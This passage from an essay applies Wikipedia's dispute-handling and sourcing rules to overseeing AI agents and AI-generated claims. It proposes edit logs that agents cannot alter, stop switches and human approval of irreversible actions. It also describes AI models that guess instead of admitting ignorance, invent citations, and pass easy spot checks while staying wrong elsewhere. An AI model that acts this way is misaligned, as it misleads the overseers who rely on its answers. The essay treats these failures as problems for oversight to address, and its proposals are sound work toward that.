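Kumar and colleagues then showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier was right 86% of the time, but this was not a fair test of judgment because it had information the people lacked, including the author's editing history and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before. The result does suggest that a reviewer should check where an entry came from before considering how convincing it seems. Overseers of an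 AI knowledge base should also keep checking random older entries, since a falsehood that passes the first review may last a long time.

### Newcomers who leave

Reverting vandals does Wikipedia little harm, but a well-meaning newcomer whose edit is reverted may stop editing. Halfaker and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether newcomers were trying to help, based on the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The volunteers did not see the dates. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

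In a statistical model of 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those who were reverted were more likely to leave, and more likely still if the revert was made with an automated tool. The evidence about tools is fairly weak (p = 0.047). Most of the fall in retention had happened by early 2007, whereas the share of reverts of well-meaning newcomers made with tools grew from almost none in 2006 to 40% in 2010. ClueBot NG was still in trials in November 2010, so it can't have caused that fall. The tools may have made an existing problem worse.

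One likely reason is that tool users rarely explain themselves. When a reverted newcomer started a discussion on an article's talk page, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Huggle replied 7% of the time on average, and the major bots never did. If an AI agent's correction is rejected without explanation, its operator can't fix the cause and the agent may submit the same correction again. A rejection should at least name the rule or missing source, which takes almost no effort when software writes the message.

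### Locking a page and holding edits back

Administrators can restrict who edits a page by protecting it at one of several levels. On English Wikipedia, semi-protection requires an account that is at least four days old and has made at least ten edits. A stronger level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit.

Protecting a page can affect who wins a dispute. In July 2022, commentators accused Wikipedia's editors of adopting the Biden administration's definition of a recession, and an edit war followed. According to *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*, administrators protected the article from edits by new users, and the remaining editors agreed to explain that definitions vary. That was a reasonable outcome, but the protection excluded most of the people who had arrived to complain. Full protection treats the two sides more equally, but it also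 stops everyone else from fixing unrelated errors.

Some editions use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds changes by new and unregistered editors until a trusted volunteer approves them. Readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Editors on German Wikipedia automatically gain this trusted status after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion et al., 2022) compared the 12 months before and after 17 language editions switched this system on. The number of bad edits visible to readers fell by 1.27 standard deviations, measured against each edition's usual variation, and the number from unregistered editors fell by 1.78. The quality of submitted edits didn't clearly change, so reviewers still had as much bad material to reject.

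The effect on newcomers was small. Among almost two million of them, the likelihood of returning within 60 days fell by about 2% in one typical case. There was also some evidence that unregistered editors contributed less. In 2014, Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker found that prepublication review reduced newcomers' productivity on English Wikipedia, in a study listed on Wikipedia's *User:Halfak (WMF)*. They looked at drafts of whole articles, where a delay holds up much more of a newcomer's work.

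Averages across 17 editions also hide large differences in waiting time. Tran and colleagues report that unregistered editors waited a median of two hours on German Wikipedia, which had about 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped allowing new installations of the system in 2017 because it was hard to maintain and took too much staff time.

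### The three-revert rule

Almost everyone agrees that vandalism should be removed, so the remedy is obvious. In an edit war, each side thinks it is repairing the article and can easily revert the other's changes, so the fight continues.

English Wikipedia introduced the three-revert rule in 2004. An editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, even if each concerns different material. Reverts of obvious vandalism don't count. Administrators can block someone who breaks the rule, or who keeps edit warring just below the limit, and persistent offenders may face heavier sanctions.

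An administrator can apply the rule without knowing who is right about the article, but it is weaker against groups. In 2008, 20 editors made 105 consecutive reverts to the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president. The rule would allow 20 people to make 60 reverts in a day. For AI agents, the limit should therefore apply to the operator or the disputed entry, not to each agent.

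ClueBot NG follows a stricter limit, normally reverting the same editor on the same page only once a day. If the editor restores the change, a person has to decide whether to keep it. This is a good default for software in general, since a second automatic revert adds no new information.

### Which version stands during a dispute

A dispute usually opens with what editors call "bold, revert, discuss", and the version from before the change usually stays up during the discussion. This is advice rather than binding policy, but it spares editors a separate argument about what to display in the meantime.

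This default favors whoever likes the old text, because they gain from a slow discussion. Page protection can favor either side, since administrators, who editors have long joked always protect the wrong version, usually lock whatever version they find.

Claims about living people are subject to stricter rules. Editors tightened these rules after an article falsely linked the American journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations. The policy, as quoted by Halfaker and colleagues, requires contentious claims with no source or a poor one to be "removed immediately and without waiting for discussion". Such removals are exempt from the three-revert rule.

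A simple calculation shows why the default should vary. Let *p* be the probability that a disputed claim is false, *H* the harm of displaying it during the dispute if it is false, and *B* the value readers lose if it is true but missing. Displaying the claim is better only if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If *H* and *B* are equal, the claim should stay up as long as it is more likely true than false. If a false claim would do 19 times as much harm as a true one would do good, it should stay up only if it has less than a 5% chance of being false. The imbalance could easily be that large for an accusation of murder, but it almost never is for a disagreement about a river's length.

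### Shared memories and knowledge bases

Suppose several purchasing agents share a database of suppliers. One reads an email and changes a supplier's bank account number. Another has an invoice with the old number and changes it back. Wikipedia's experience suggests a way to handle this, but the argument is by analogy and would need testing on real agents.

The database should keep a log of every version of the entry, with the time, the agent, its operator and the source for the change. Agents should not be able to edit this log. The log should also record which entries an agent read before each action, which Wikipedia can't do for its readers. Deleting a hoax from Wikipedia doesn't remove it from books that have already repeated it. A fictitious Aboriginal god called "Jar'Edo Wens", for example, ended up in a nonfiction book. With a record of what each agent read, an overseer who corrects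 the account number could find every payment that relied on the wrong one.

After the first revert, the database should stop accepting changes to that entry from either agent. The old number would stay, marked as disputed, and agents would hold payments to that supplier until someone had checked it. Keeping the old value with a warning would be enough for most entries. But if an entry could seriously harm someone if wrong, such as a note that a customer has committed fraud, the database should hide it during the dispute unless it has a good source.

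Permissions can also be graded. A new agent's changes might wait for approval while other agents go on reading the approved version, as under FlaggedRevs. But reviews could fall behind, as they did in the Russian case. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and reviewers can check 200, the backlog grows by 800 a day. It would be better to hold back only changes to sensitive fields, such as bank details, and to check a random sample of the rest.

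The overseer also needs to be able to stop an agent without first winning the argument, because a mistaken stop usually loses some time, while a mistaken decision to continue may do much more harm. The agent could state its objection after it has stopped. Any administrator can turn off ClueBot NG, for example, by changing one page to "False".

Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could corrupt the data, and holding a payment past its deadline could lose a contract. The default should favor whichever option people can reverse most easily, even if that means letting the action proceed. Designers should build in safe stopping points. Since the overseer may be a party to the dispute, a stop should decide only what happens until the dispute is settled, and it should be logged with a reason.

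### Actions that nobody can revert

Wikipedia's approach depends on being able to revert edits, but much of what AI agents do outside a database can't be undone. If an agent has already paid the wrong account, restoring the old account number in the database won't bring the money back.

Designers can make some actions easier to undo. A payment system can wait an hour before sending money, and a file system can move "deleted" data to an archive for 30 days. Leaks are harder to undo. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again. Wikipedia's administrators face the same problem, since they can hide an old version of a page but can't control copies that people have already made.

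Screening tools also need a different threshold when actions are irreversible. It is acceptable for ClueBot NG to miss 60% of vandalism because patrollers and editors with watchlists can still catch it later. A later check can't undo a completed bank transfer, so a tool that screens transfers should flag far more cases for a person to approve, even though this causes more false alarms. A threshold as loose as the patrollers' would still miss about 9% of bad transfers, so a person should approve every large transfer, permanent deletion and release of private data, whatever its score.

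The overseer should decide in advance which tools and actions this covers, because an agent may wrongly believe it can undo something. The list should also be short. Huggle makes it easy to judge hundreds of edits in a row, and a person approving hundreds of agent actions a day could easily stop reading them.

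## Deciding what evidence counts: source rules and claims that no source can settle

Hiding a disputed claim or restoring an older version only gives people time to work out which version is right. Wikipedia's editors mostly decide this by comparing the text with published sources. Their rules cover who has to find a source, what it must contain and how good it must be. The rules are much less useful for claims that nobody has published, which AI models now produce in large numbers.

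### Who has to find the source

Wikipedia's verifiability policy places the burden of proof on editors who add or restore a claim. They meet it by citing a reliable source that "directly supports" the claim, meaning that the source contains the information explicitly. Anyone may remove a claim that lacks such a source. Editors often add a "citation needed" tag first to give others time to find one, but not if the claim could damage a living person's reputation.

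Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who still wants to remove the claim has to name a specific problem, such as a cited passage that doesn't support the claim. This rule would help in the earlier case, where a reviewer rejected a model's correct answer about COVID-19. If the model had supplied a source, the reviewer would have had to open it and explain what was wrong.

Some claims need more evidence than others. A claim that contradicts the prevailing view in a field, or that seems important but appears in no mainstream publication, needs several high-quality sources. But Wikipedia's no original research policy lets editors write that Paris is the capital of France without a citation, because sources obviously exist and nobody is likely to object. AI models could follow the same rule, since citing every sentence would make the important citations harder to find.

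### Conclusions that no source has drawn

The same policy excludes conclusions that an editor reaches by combining sources, even if each source is reliable. In its example, an editor writes that the UN aims to maintain international peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", which implies that the UN has failed. If the editor changes "but" to "and" and writes "only 160 wars", the same two facts suggest that it has succeeded. Neither version belongs in an article unless a reliable source has made that argument.

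Language models combine sources in many of their answers. A tool that checks each fact against its citation would pass both sentences about the UN, so it would also have to check whether any source draws the conclusion they imply together.

Routine calculations, such as converting units or working out someone's age, are an exception. Editors can also use primary sources (original documents and firsthand accounts), but only for plain descriptions that any educated person could confirm by reading the source. An overseer could use an AI agent's activity log in the same way, to confirm that the agent opened a customer file, but would need other evidence to establish why.

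A complete ban on new conclusions would make most AI models far less useful. It would be better for the model to label its own conclusions and list the facts behind them, so that an overseer can check the facts against sources and judge the reasoning separately. Wikipedia has a precedent for this, because its ban doesn't apply to talk pages, where editors have to reason about sources to decide what the article should contain.

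### Grading sources

A source can be reliable for one claim and useless for another. A company's website is acceptable evidence of when the company says it was founded, but not of whether its rival's product is dangerous. Newspapers are good sources for many claims, but not for medical ones.

Editors kept having the same arguments about the same publications, so in 2018 they started a list of "perennial sources" that records the outcomes. It covered 356 web domains by September 2021, according to Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. There are five grades:

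| Grade | What it means for editors | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it within its area of expertise | *The New York Times* |
| Marginally reliable | They have not agreed, or extra conditions apply | *National Review* |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They should not cite it, apart from narrow exceptions | *Daily Mail* |
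| Blacklisted | The software refuses to save a link to it | Natural News |

Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* gives some publications more than one grade. It rates the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on most other subjects. The technology site CNET has different grades for three periods, and the lowest begins in November 2022, when the site started publishing AI-written articles full of errors. An AI system that stores one score per website would lose these distinctions. The list also advises editors to read the discussions behind a grade when in doubt.

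Most websites have no grade, because editors grade only those they have argued about repeatedly. Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources explains that editors seldom deprecate obvious cases, such as the satirical site The Onion. A search tool that excluded deprecated sites and trusted everything else would therefore accept The Onion as evidence.

### The Daily Mail decision

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source that editors deprecated. They had been discussing its reliability since at least early 2015, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement in Press Gazette. In January 2017 an editor proposed a request for comment (RfC), and the discussion ended on February 8. The closing statement, quoted by TheJournal.ie, "generally prohibited" citing the paper, "especially when other more reliable sources exist", because of its "reputation for poor fact checking,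 sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication".

Software enforces most deprecations. If an unregistered user or an account less than seven days old adds a link to a deprecated source, a bot usually reverts the edit. Other editors see a warning, and if they dismiss it, the software tags the edit. Editors can still cite the *Mail* as evidence of its own views. Some participants in the discussion thought it had been more reliable in the past. *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017) reports that some editors objected when the press called the decision a "ban".

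*The Times*, quoted in Press Gazette, thought the editors were motivated less by accuracy than by "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". A *Mail* spokesman said the paper had banned its own journalists from using Wikipedia as their sole source. Editors later challenged the decision, and a second RfC upheld it in 2019.

If critics say a newspaper's low reliability grade reflects bias, its poor reputation is a weak defense of the grade, because people who dislike a newspaper's politics may be more likely to remember its mistakes. A list of specific false stories it published is stronger evidence, since anyone can look them up. Whoever grades sources for an AI system should keep such a list for each source with a low grade.

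Deprecating a source mainly saves time, because editors don't have to repeat an argument whenever a newcomer cites the same tabloid. An overseer who handles thousands of AI claims a day would need something similar.

### Why check sources instead of truth?

Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to describe its standard as "verifiability, not truth". The phrase bothered some editors. *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay on Wikipedia, argues that text must match known facts as well as have a source. The policy allows for this, because editors can agree to omit a sourced claim, for example if it looks like a misprint.

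The philosophical defense of source checking starts from how readers form beliefs. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, Fallis (2008) argues that false information does less damage when people can easily find out that it is probably false. He also notes that readers of traditional encyclopedias rarely know who wrote an entry and trust it because they trust the process that produced it. Wikipedia shows more of its process than most publications do.

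Magnus (2009) is less confident in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, because contributors can make up sources or misread real ones, and readers are unlikely to check a source that isn't online. Anyone who did check every source would lose the convenience of using an encyclopedia. Magnus once added 28 small falsehoods to biographies of philosophers, and editors corrected or flagged only ten of them within 48 hours.

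He also explains why a plausible claim may deserve little trust. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed claims are false, and editors delete 95% of these because they look wrong. The remaining text contains 100 true claims and 45 false ones, so almost a third of the claims are false even though they all look reasonable. Training an AI model on reviewers' ratings may have a similar effect if reviewers catch only the errors that look wrong.

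Magnus also argues against a common kind of spot check, in which people test an unfamiliar source on things they already know and then trust it on the rest. He imagines an evil twin who knows exactly what you know and lies about everything else. The twin would pass every such test. An AI model could also pass and still be wrong elsewhere, without any intent to deceive, because training corrects it mostly where reviewers can check. Overseers should therefore select claims at random, including ones that take effort to check, rather than selecting the easy ones.

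### How good Wikipedia's references are

Baigutanova and colleagues used a machine-learning classifier to identify sentences that need a citation and counted how many had one. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of these sentences without a citation fell by about 20 percentage points, and more than 60% now have one. Deprecated and blacklisted sources made up less than 1% of references throughout.

The list of perennial sources seems to have reduced the use of unreliable sources. The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 domains that editors later deprecated or blacklisted fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% afterwards. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 dubious news sites on a list from outside Wikipedia stayed at 0.65%. A general improvement in sourcing should have lowered both figures. The comparison is imperfect, since editors chose the 54 domains partly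 because they were already arguing about them. The median time before someone removed a reference to one of these domains also fell by more than two-thirds once the domain was on the list, though this excludes the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*.

These figures don't measure whether the sources support the sentences that cite them. Readers seldom find out, since only about 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation.

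Software can do some of this checking. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) describes SIDE, an early tool that could suggest sources to editors when a claim needed a citation. Newer language models can also read a source and judge whether it supports a claim. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, a committee of model judges usually agreed with human reviewers on this task.

Finding a source that contradicts a claim is harder, because the relevant page could be anywhere. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to look for contradictions within Wikipedia. It searches for related pages, reads them and uses what it finds to choose its next search. Out of 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia, it flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those (3.3%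 of the 700) contradicted another statement on the site. The true rate is probably higher, since the system must have missed some.

Almost half of CLAIRE's alarms were therefore false. In a separate test, it had about a 75% chance of scoring a contradicted fact higher than an uncontradicted one, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would probably do better. Despite its errors, CLAIRE was useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and any other tools they chose.

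Semnani and colleagues also looked at FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking software. Other Wikipedia pages contradicted 7.3% of the claims that the dataset labels as supported. Software that stops at the first supporting passage would miss these contradictions.

### Sources that copied the encyclopedia

Circular sourcing begins when someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia and a journalist or author repeats it. Another editor then cites that article or book as support. The claim now has a respectable reference, but its only basis is the original edit. The fictitious god "Jar'Edo Wens" made it from Wikipedia into a nonfiction book, which an editor could then have cited to support the Wikipedia article.

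The verifiability policy prohibits citing Wikipedia, websites that copy it and publications that rely on it. An editor who suspects copying can use the page history to see when the claim first appeared. A source published before then can't have copied the claim from the article, but a later source that gives no evidence of its own deserves suspicion.

Sources that copy each other can make a weak claim look well supported. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a typical source is four times as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent sources printing the claim would raise the odds that it is true to 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds would be only 4 to 1.

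Fallis thought readers could spot copies fairly easily because many websites reproduced Wikipedia word for word. Magnus replied that an old copy may no longer resemble the current page, and that people also repeat claims in their own words. Language models make copies even harder to spot because developers train them on Wikipedia, and they can restate its errors in new words in articles for other websites. Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text does nothing about those articles until someone cites them. Editors have also deprecated Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by an AI model.

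When two AI models give conflicting answers and one cites three websites in support, the judge should trace each site back to its own evidence before counting it. If none of the sites cites any evidence, the judge should count all three as one source at most.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes invent references, with a plausible author, title and journal. These are fairly easy to catch, because a search for the work finds nothing. A citation to a real work that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch, because someone has to read the work to notice.

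One likely cause is that models guess when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

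These percentages are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, the first answers 59% incorrectly and the second 4%, and both decline the rest. The first model gives about 18 wrong answers, so roughly 20% of its answers are wrong. The second gives about one, so less than 2% of its answers are wrong. A judge who knew these rates could reasonably give more weight to the second model's answer, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

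The test covers facts in general, so it doesn't measure how often models invent citations. The differences between models are still large enough that an overseer should know the rate for the model in use.

### A procedure for a disputed AI claim

Wikipedia's rules suggest the following procedure. Wikipedia has long used the individual parts, but the case for using them together on AI claims rests on argument rather than findings.

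1. Write the claim as a single statement that could be true or false.
2. Ask the model that made the claim to cite a source and quote the relevant passage.
3. Retrieve the source independently, without relying on the model's copy. A paywall is not a reason to reject it.
4. Check that the passage explicitly supports the claim, including its dates, numbers and degree of certainty.
5. Grade the source for this particular claim, and check whether it copied from somewhere else.
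6. Search for reliable sources that contradict it.
7. If the claim fails steps 2 to 5, mark it "unsupported" and record where it failed. If step 6 turns up a serious conflict, mark it "disputed".

For example, Semnani and colleagues found a contradiction on Wikipedia about the French noble title of Châtellerault. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received it in 1515, but a table gave the date as 1492. Suppose one AI model dates the title to 1515, another dates it to 1492, and each cites a Wikipedia page.

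Both pages exist and contain the dates, so both citations pass steps 3 and 4. They fail step 5 because anyone can edit Wikipedia. The overseer marks both claims "unsupported" and asks for better sources.

François was born in 1492, so whoever made the table may have entered his year of birth by mistake. An editor couldn't put this theory in an article, because it would be original research, but an overseer can use it to decide which date to investigate first.

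Now suppose the first model finds a scholarly history of the French nobility that gives 1515 and cites the royal document creating the title. The second finds two genealogy websites, both newer than the Wikipedia table and both without references. The history passes step 5, and the websites probably copied the table. If a further search finds no reliable source for 1492, the overseer can accept 1515 without knowing anything about French dukes.

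The procedure would be too slow to apply to every sentence a model writes. Software could handle steps 2 to 4 for most claims, and people could review failed checks, serious disputes and a random sample of the claims that passed.

### When the claim is new

If a model has discovered something, there is no published source for it. Wikipedia leaves such a discovery out until someone else publishes it. Its no original research policy quotes Jimmy Wales, who said that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not". The rule makes sense for volunteers who can't assess a proof, but an overseer who followed it would have to ignore some of the most valuable work that AI models do.

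On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Under Wikipedia's rules, the manuscripts would have counted as self-published sources for exceptional claims, which are among the weakest kinds of source.

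But about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already checked. Anyone can rerun the check and get the same answer.

Fallis wrote that Wikipedia does not "directly bump up against reality" in the way some other collaborative projects do. A false sentence can therefore stay on Wikipedia indefinitely. Code for the Linux operating system, by contrast, has to work, and if a volunteer in an online search for large primes reports a new one, others can test the number.

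Proof checking also helps when a model knows more than its overseer, because the overseer can run a proof checker even if they can't follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem and that the proof contains no extra assumptions. This requires some mathematical knowledge, though usually much less than following the proof. A checker will catch a wrong sign in a step of the argument, but it may miss one in the theorem if the altered theorem is also true.

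That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without such code. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but it counts only the errors found within a day, so it is weak evidence of how many remain. The number of attempts behind a set of results also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. As in Magnus's example, a collection of plausible proofs could contain many false ones if most of the original attempts failed and the screening was imperfect. The right label for the unchecked manuscripts is "unsupported" until a mathematician has reviewed them or someone has written the proof code.

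Outside mathematics, the checks are weaker. An overseer can test a claim that a model's new program runs twice as fast as the old one by running both, preferably on inputs new to the model. For a claimed pattern in a dataset, rerunning the analysis will reveal a mistake in the code but not an error in the data.

Claims about the physical world may need an experiment, and one positive result is often not enough. Suppose that 10% of a model's hypotheses are true, and that an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. After one positive result, a hypothesis has a 64% chance of being true. After a second, independent positive result, the chance rises to about 97%. The second experiment may cost as much as the first and take months, so overseers will have to choose which claims are worth testing twice.

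No source can settle some claims, such as a model's report that it opened a file by accident or its prediction about an election two years away. "Unsupported" is an accurate label for these claims as long as nobody takes it to mean "false". This distinction matters most in training. If reviewers mark down every claim without a source, they will teach the model to repeat what people have already published and withhold new findings.

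## Discussing a dispute and closing it

When editors have good sources on both sides of a dispute, or agree on the facts but not on which ones belong in the article, they have to talk it through. Wikipedia's editors call the result a consensus, meaning the outcome that the arguments best support under policy. The request for comment (RfC) is one of their main formal ways of reaching consensus, and researchers have shown where it fails.

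### From question to closing statement

An RfC usually goes like this:

1. An editor who has failed to settle the matter on the talk page writes a short, neutral question there and adds a tag.
2. A bot lists the question by subject and notifies a random selection of editors who have volunteered to comment on RfCs. Editors can also post notices elsewhere, as long as they don't invite only people who will agree with them.
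3. Participants comment and give reasons. About half of RfCs include a section where people write "support" or "oppose".
4. The discussion stays open for at least a week in most cases. After 30 days the bot removes the tag, unless someone extends the discussion.
5. If the outcome isn't obvious, someone asks for a closer, an editor who took no part. The closer reads the whole discussion and writes a statement giving the outcome and the reasons.
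6. Anyone who disagrees can question the closer or ask other editors to review the decision.

Wikipedia's closure requests page lets any uninvolved editor close most discussions, provided they are prepared to "discuss and justify" their reasons.

The question needs to be clear even more than it needs to be neutral. Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ* advises that a slanted question rarely sways editors and is no reason to stop an RfC. An unclear question does more damage, because the closers may have to guess what the answers mean. In an RfC about creating articles in bulk, editors ranked seven options. The three closers, RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor, wrote in *Arbitration Committee/Requests for comment/Article creation at scale/Closing statement* (2022) that the wording left it unclear how to score the results, "so we needed to improvise". They chose a points system, under which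 everyone's second choice can beat the option that most people ranked first. This meant they chose part of the decision rule after the votes were in.

### How a closer weighs arguments

Wikipedia's consensus policy puts the quality of an argument above the number of people who make it. An objection like "I just don't like it" usually counts for nothing. Numbers still matter when the arguments are about equally good. Spartaz, an editor who closes deletion discussions, writes in the essay *Closing AFDs* that it is foolish to prefer one well-argued comment to ten equally well-argued ones on the other side.

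Suppose editors are discussing whether an article on a herbal supplement should say that it prevents colds. Twelve people take part:

| Position and argument | Editors | How the closer treats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add: "It works for me" | 5 | Personal experience is not a published source |
| Add: the manufacturer's website says so | 2 | The website is not reliable for a medical claim |
| Add: no reason given | 1 | There is no argument to weigh |
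| Leave out: two systematic reviews found no effect | 3 | Both sources are reliable and address the question |
| Leave out: "All supplements are scams" | 1 | This is an opinion about a different question |

The count is eight to four for adding the claim, but the closer should find a consensus to leave it out. The closer also discounts weak arguments on the winning side. If two supporters had cited a third, equally good review that found a small benefit, both sides would have had a serious case and the result would be much less certain.

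A group of editors also can't suspend a general policy for their own article. Spartaz gives the example of a discussion where most participants want to delete an article about a primary school, contrary to a wider agreement on how to treat such articles.

This leaves closers a lot of room to favor their own opinions. One experienced closer said that bad closings come mainly from people with strong views who "just write their own view as the result". A reader can check for this by tracing each reason in the closing statement back to a comment in the discussion. A closer who knows of an important source that nobody mentioned should join the discussion and let someone else close it.

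### When there is no consensus

A closer should find "no consensus" when good arguments on each side have comparable support, or when too few people have taken part to tell. Wikipedia's consensus policy sets out what usually happens next:

| Subject of the discussion | Usual result without consensus |
| --- | --- |
| Adding, changing or removing text | The earlier version stays |
| A contentious claim about a living person | Editors often remove the claim |
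| A suspected copyright violation | Editors remove the material |
| A link to an outside website | Editors remove the link until there is a consensus for it |
| Deleting an article | The article stays |
| An article's title | The most recent stable title stays |

These defaults give one side a reason to prevent agreement. In *Consensus/Archive 20*, an archive of Wikipedia's consensus policy talk page, an editor complains about large discussions in which one group cites policies and the other simply asks for an exception. The editor writes that if the argument is long and heated enough, the outcome is almost always "no consensus", and the second group gets its exception. Closers can avoid this by discounting weak arguments before deciding whether the discussion is deadlocked, so eight supporters without a usable source don't create a deadlock over the supplement.

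### Why a third of RfCs go stale

After a finding of "no consensus", editors at least know which text stands, but many RfCs end without any finding. Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger studied English Wikipedia's RfCs from 2011 to 2017. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) reports the work in detail, and Im (2018) published the dataset of 7,316 RfCs as *rfc.sql*.

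The researchers could classify 7,087 of the disputes. Closers formally closed 57.7%, and editors ended another 9.5% informally, for example because everyone agreed. The remaining 32.9% went stale, meaning the discussion died down and the bot removed the tag. Some of these had probably been settled, since participants sometimes see an obvious consensus and leave without removing the tag.

Finding someone to close an RfC was harder than attracting outsiders to it. An average RfC drew 34 comments from 12 people, and more than half of its participants had never edited that talk page before. Formal closings came an average of 17 days after the last comment, a wait that made up 37% of the RfC's total length. Only 759 people closed any RfCs in those seven years, and 57% of them closed just one.

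To find out why RfCs go unclosed, the researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers and read 40 randomly chosen unclosed discussions. In 22 of the 40, participants had commented on the RfC itself. Fourteen of these had a problem caused by the person who started the RfC, such as a vague question, biased wording or selective invitations. In four, the participants bickered so much that newcomers struggled to follow the discussion, and in four the answer seemed too obvious to need a closing. The other 18 had no such comments, though a lack of outside interest may explain why some of them went unclosed.

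The closers gave reasons that a reader of the discussions would not see. Six of the ten mentioned not knowing enough about a subject, and six mentioned discussions too complicated to understand. Some left the angriest disputes to people with more authority. One recalled looking at huge policy discussions and thinking, "Whoa, no way." Another had closed a fight between two large factions, and opponents brought it up when this closer later applied for a position on Wikipedia. Closers are volunteers, so they can avoid this trouble by picking easier cases. Assigning each case to a closer would reduce this problem, but the organization would need to protect closers from retaliation.

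Im and colleagues also trained models to predict which RfCs would go stale, using 61 features such as the number of comments, the participants' experience and the tone of the discussion. With data from the whole discussion, the best model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always guessing that an RfC would close. Judging by its precision and recall, the model caught only about half of the RfCs that went stale, and about a third of its warnings were false.

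MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* gives the accuracy as 75% within one week, but Zhang's own account puts it above 70% after a week and approaching 75% later. When someone first opened an RfC, the models did about as well as assuming it would close. The wording of the question may still matter, because the models measured its length and tone but had no direct measure of its clarity. A warning after a week could still be useful if it only prompts someone to invite more people.

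### Making long discussions easier to close

The longest discussion in the dataset had 2,375 comments, and closers described spending several hours on their hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues built a web tool, Wikum, to split up this work. A user summarizes a few related comments, and the summary replaces them on the screen. Later summaries combine earlier ones until one short text covers the whole discussion. Readers can open any summary to see the comments underneath.

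Summarizing summaries adds little reading. If each summary is one-fifth as long as the text it replaces, summarizing *w* words shortens the discussion by 4*w*/5. People can therefore summarize a discussion of *W* words by reading at most 5*W*/4 words and writing at most *W*/4. For a discussion of 10,000 words, they would read at most 12,500 words and write at most 2,500.

In a laboratory test, 20 people took turns summarizing long discussions in Wikum and in Google Docs. They completed all the summaries in Wikum but none in Google Docs, partly because in Google Docs they were reluctant to edit one another's work and kept adding to the end. A second test with 13 readers suggested that Wikum's summaries were easier to use, but the differences were not statistically significant.

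Eight experienced closers then tried Wikum on real discussions. Six worked alone, on discussions of 45 to 139 comments, and spent between 28 minutes and about two and a half hours. The other two shared a discussion of 202 comments. Zhang found the tool particularly effective for open-ended discussions, and it let closers stop and resume later without losing their place. The closers had volunteered for the trial, which had no comparison group and didn't measure whether Wikum improved their decisions.

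Language models can now write such summaries in seconds. Wikum's links from each summary to the original comments may be more useful than the time it saves, because a closer can use them to check what a summary left out. Some readers in the laboratory said they would go back to the original comments if they didn't trust a summary.

### Which disagreements escalate

Most disputes never reach a closer, and the way people argue may affect which ones do. In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos drew on a collection of 7,425 talk page disputes to compare 201 that went to a volunteer mediator with others of the same length that did not. The disputes that stayed on the talk page had more hedging, such as "perhaps" or "it seems", more deference and longer gaps between replies. "You", "I" and citations of Wikipedia's policies were more common in disputes that escalated.

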